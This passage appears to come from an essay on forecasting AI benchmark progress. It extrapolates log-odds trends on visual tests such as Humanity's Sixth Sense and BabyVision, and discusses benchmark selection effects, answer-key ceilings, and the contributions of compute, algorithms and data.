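| Test | Start (%) | Median forecast for end of 2025 (%) | Result (%) | Difference in log-odds |
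|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35 | 62 | 82 | +1.03 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0 | 40 | 40.7 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0 | 88 | 80.9 | −0.55 |

OSWorld is the only one of these that depends much on looking at a screen, and even forecasters with very high expectations underestimated the result. Epoch AI first scored it at 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, both above the forecast. One test isn't enough to show that people now underestimate progress in vision, especially since better planning and the use of code also raise OSWorld scores.

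The miss on programming was one of several. Kokotajlo was also lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, which predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. A forecaster at Planned Obsolescence was also somewhat too optimistic about test scores for 2025, but much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. The direction of the 2022 error is therefore a poor guide to the direction of the next one.

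### Extending a line on the log-odds scale

Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of what ordinary photos and videos imply, is a good candidate for extrapolation because the gap between models and people is large. The best model scored 55.4% in autumn 2026, or 0.22 in log-odds. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* reports a human score of 93.1%, or 2.60, which leaves a gap of 2.38.

One way to estimate when models will close it is to borrow the rate from another visual test. On *BabyVision*, the best score without tools was 49.7% in January 2026 and had reached 82.0% by December. In log-odds, that is a rise from −0.01 to 1.52, or 1.53. Spread over 11 months, it comes to 0.139 per month. At this rate, the gap on Humanity's Sixth Sense would close in

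2.38/0.139 = 17 months

Counting from October 2026, that is March 2028.

The other method uses the gains between model generations on Humanity's Sixth Sense itself. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, scored 30.0%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.6% about three months later. In log-odds, these scores are −0.85 and −0.14, a gain of 0.71, or 0.237 per month. At that rate, the gap would close in 10 months, in August 2027.

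The two dates are seven months apart, which might seem reassuringly close. But the result depends heavily on which models the line goes through:

| Basis for the rate | Gain per month | Gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| BabyVision, January to December | 0.139 | March 2028 |
| Claude Opus 5 to 5.5, about three months | 0.20 | October 2027 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, about three months | 0.237 | August 2027 |
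| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol, about two months | 0.028 | Late 2033 |
| GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, about one month | 0.65 | February 2027 |

The last two rows split the Sol line's progress at GPT-6 Sol, which scored 31.2%. An extrapolation made in September would have put a solution seven years away, while one based only on the next update would have put it within four months. The cheaper Luna model did not improve from one version to the next, so its trend never reaches the human score.

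Even the three-month rate for Sol is uncertain. The margins of error on the two scores are 3.3 and 3.8 points. If the errors are independent, the gain in log-odds could plausibly be from 0.49 to 0.93, which would put the date between June 2027 and January 2028. This range accounts only for chance in which tasks the test includes, and it assumes that the rate stays the same.

The forecast also depends on the choice of scale. BabyVision scores rose by 32.3 percentage points in 11 months, and a straight line at that pace would close the 37.7-point gap by November 2027, four months earlier than the log-odds line. Log-odds are the better choice because a straight line in percentage points soon passes 100%. But progress may not follow a straight line on either scale, and two BabyVision scores can't show whether it does, because a line fits any two points perfectly.

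### Why new tests mislead

Researchers have little reason to publish a test that models already pass, so they publish tests with a large gap between models and people. A list of new tests therefore makes models look worse than a random sample of visual tasks would. It also makes later progress look faster, because tests chosen for low scores leave plenty of room for improvement.

Selecting individual questions has a stronger effect. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. Researchers run it once and keep only the roughly 500 questions it fails. That run scores zero on the new test by construction, but a second run of the same model would score about 50%. A chart of the two runs would show a large improvement even though the model hadn't changed.

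Selection has a weaker effect in practice because models usually fail the same hard questions again. It should still matter for WorldBench, whose creators revised questions until a leading model got them wrong, but much less for Humanity's Sixth Sense, whose reviewers didn't select tasks that models had failed. A rapid rise in scores on Humanity's Sixth Sense would therefore be better evidence of progress than an equal rise on a test built from questions that models got wrong.

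Training aimed at a published test can also make scores rise faster than the earlier trend. Now that the questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense are public, further gains could come from training on similar tasks. Some respondents to the 2025 survey made this argument about programming, noting that companies assign staff to raise SWE-bench scores. They still overestimated that year's result, so a strong incentive to improve on a test doesn't guarantee fast gains.

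Faulty questions slow the rise in benchmark scores near the top of the scale. Understanding AI describes how scores typically start low, rise steeply and then level off below 100%. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. A straight line through the first two scores, plotted as log-odds, would have predicted about 97% by 2025. But about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without reproducing those errors.

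Humanity's Sixth Sense may have a similar ceiling. If 5% of its reference answers were wrong, a model that matched none of the wrong ones would need to get 98% of the others right to score 93.1%. The human score partly accounts for such errors, since people were graded against the same answer key. But people may share the question writers' assumptions, such as whether a leaning book counts as movable, while a model may not share them even if it perceives the shelf accurately.

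### Compute, algorithms and data

A trend in test scores also depends on what drives it. Epoch AI's essay treated compute as the main driver of the coming jump and predicted that a typical new model would use about 3×10²⁶ operations. Models improved a great deal, although Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)).

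The word "most" allows for exceptions, and one commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the statement is consistent with the largest Claude models having used more. The statement also covers only one company. Still, Anthropic's models were among the best of the year, so a forecast based only on the size of training runs would have underestimated progress.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though he considers compute perhaps the most important resource for research. His account concerns pretraining loss, a model's average penalty when predicting the next token, which OpenAI had suggested using to decide when companies should slow down. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it omits everything a model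 learns from reinforcement learning.

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A forecaster who extended the trend in loss in 2024 would have completely missed the arrival of reasoning models. The scores measure general capability, so they don't show how much of the gain carried over to vision.

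Earlier forecasters made a similar mistake about algorithms. According to a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson predicted spending and hardware prices quite well, but they expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, the predicted rate would make algorithms 3.7 times as efficient, and the actual rate would make them 243 times as efficient. Cotra's estimate came mainly from a study of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the rate measured on vision was much too low for language.

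The effects of algorithms and compute are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a method that improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a small training run but by four times in a large one. If training runs stopped growing, some of the future gains attributed to algorithms would be lost.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

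software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI quadruples the amount of research labour, progress is 2.1 times as fast if compute stays the same and four times as fast if compute also quadruples. METR estimated that AI accounts for 80% of the recent acceleration of Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more compute. On either estimate, AI is speeding up the research that produces the next models, so progress could be faster than the past trend implies. A shortage of chips or money would have the opposite effect.

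Data can change the rate too. In 2023, a commenter on Jay's list warned that text was running out. The commenter argued that unless developers found a good source of synthetic data, they would spend most of their compute on multimodal training and progress might slow for years. The doubt about multimodal data was reasonable, since images have done little to improve text reasoning in experiments. But the slowdown didn't come, partly because developers learned to train models on the models' own successful answers. The same method should work for visual puzzles with answers that a program can check. It is harder to apply to questions whose answers a program can't easily check, such as why a man in a video stopped running.

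### How wide the margins should be

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini argues for wide margins of error. He would not be surprised if, within three to five years, language models outperformed experts at most economically useful mental work, or if they only became cheaper and somewhat better.

He argues for a possible plateau by analogy with space travel. NASA's share of the US federal budget grew tenfold in three years from 1958, then fourfold in the next four. Someone extrapolating in the mid-1960s would have expected a base on the Moon. Instead, the share halved within five years and never recovered, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. People had stopped wanting to pay for rockets, even though the rockets hadn't reached a physical limit, and they could also stop wanting to pay for ever larger training runs.

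Carlini argues that the trend should be taken seriously because critics keep naming limits that models then pass. We know from physics that a hot-air balloon can't reach the Moon, but we know of no comparable law that limits language models. He suggests that if a trend has held while computing grew by six orders of magnitude, perhaps the person who expects it to stop should have to explain why. He admits that he used to make the critics' mistake.

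Carlini also offered a kind of bet. If someone proposed tasks that people find trivial and was confident that no model could solve them soon, he would give models about a 70% chance of solving them within a year or two. BabyVision is close to such a set of tasks. In its first year, the best score without tools rose from about 50% to most of the way to the adults' 94.1%, so Carlini would be well on the way to winning.

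In March 2025, Carlini cited GPT-4.5 as a sign that larger models were bringing smaller gains and that progress might plateau. Kaplan's figures suggest that he was right about that model, but o3 did better with a different kind of training, so the example ended up supporting the trend. Overall trends can outlast the methods behind them, because companies switch when one method stops producing gains. This is the best reason to trust a broad trend more than an explanation based on a single cause, but it gives less support to extrapolating from a few months of scores on one test.

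A reasonable central guess is that the best model will match people on Humanity's Sixth Sense around the end of 2027. The range should be wide, from spring 2027 to 2030 or later, and it extends further on the late side because many things can slow the last few points of improvement.

Readers can check the guess well before then. If the best model improves at BabyVision's rate, it should score about 79% in June 2027, or about 89% at the rate of the Sol models. A score of 65% would mean progress had slowed to 0.05 per month, and at that pace models wouldn't reach the human score until autumn 2030.
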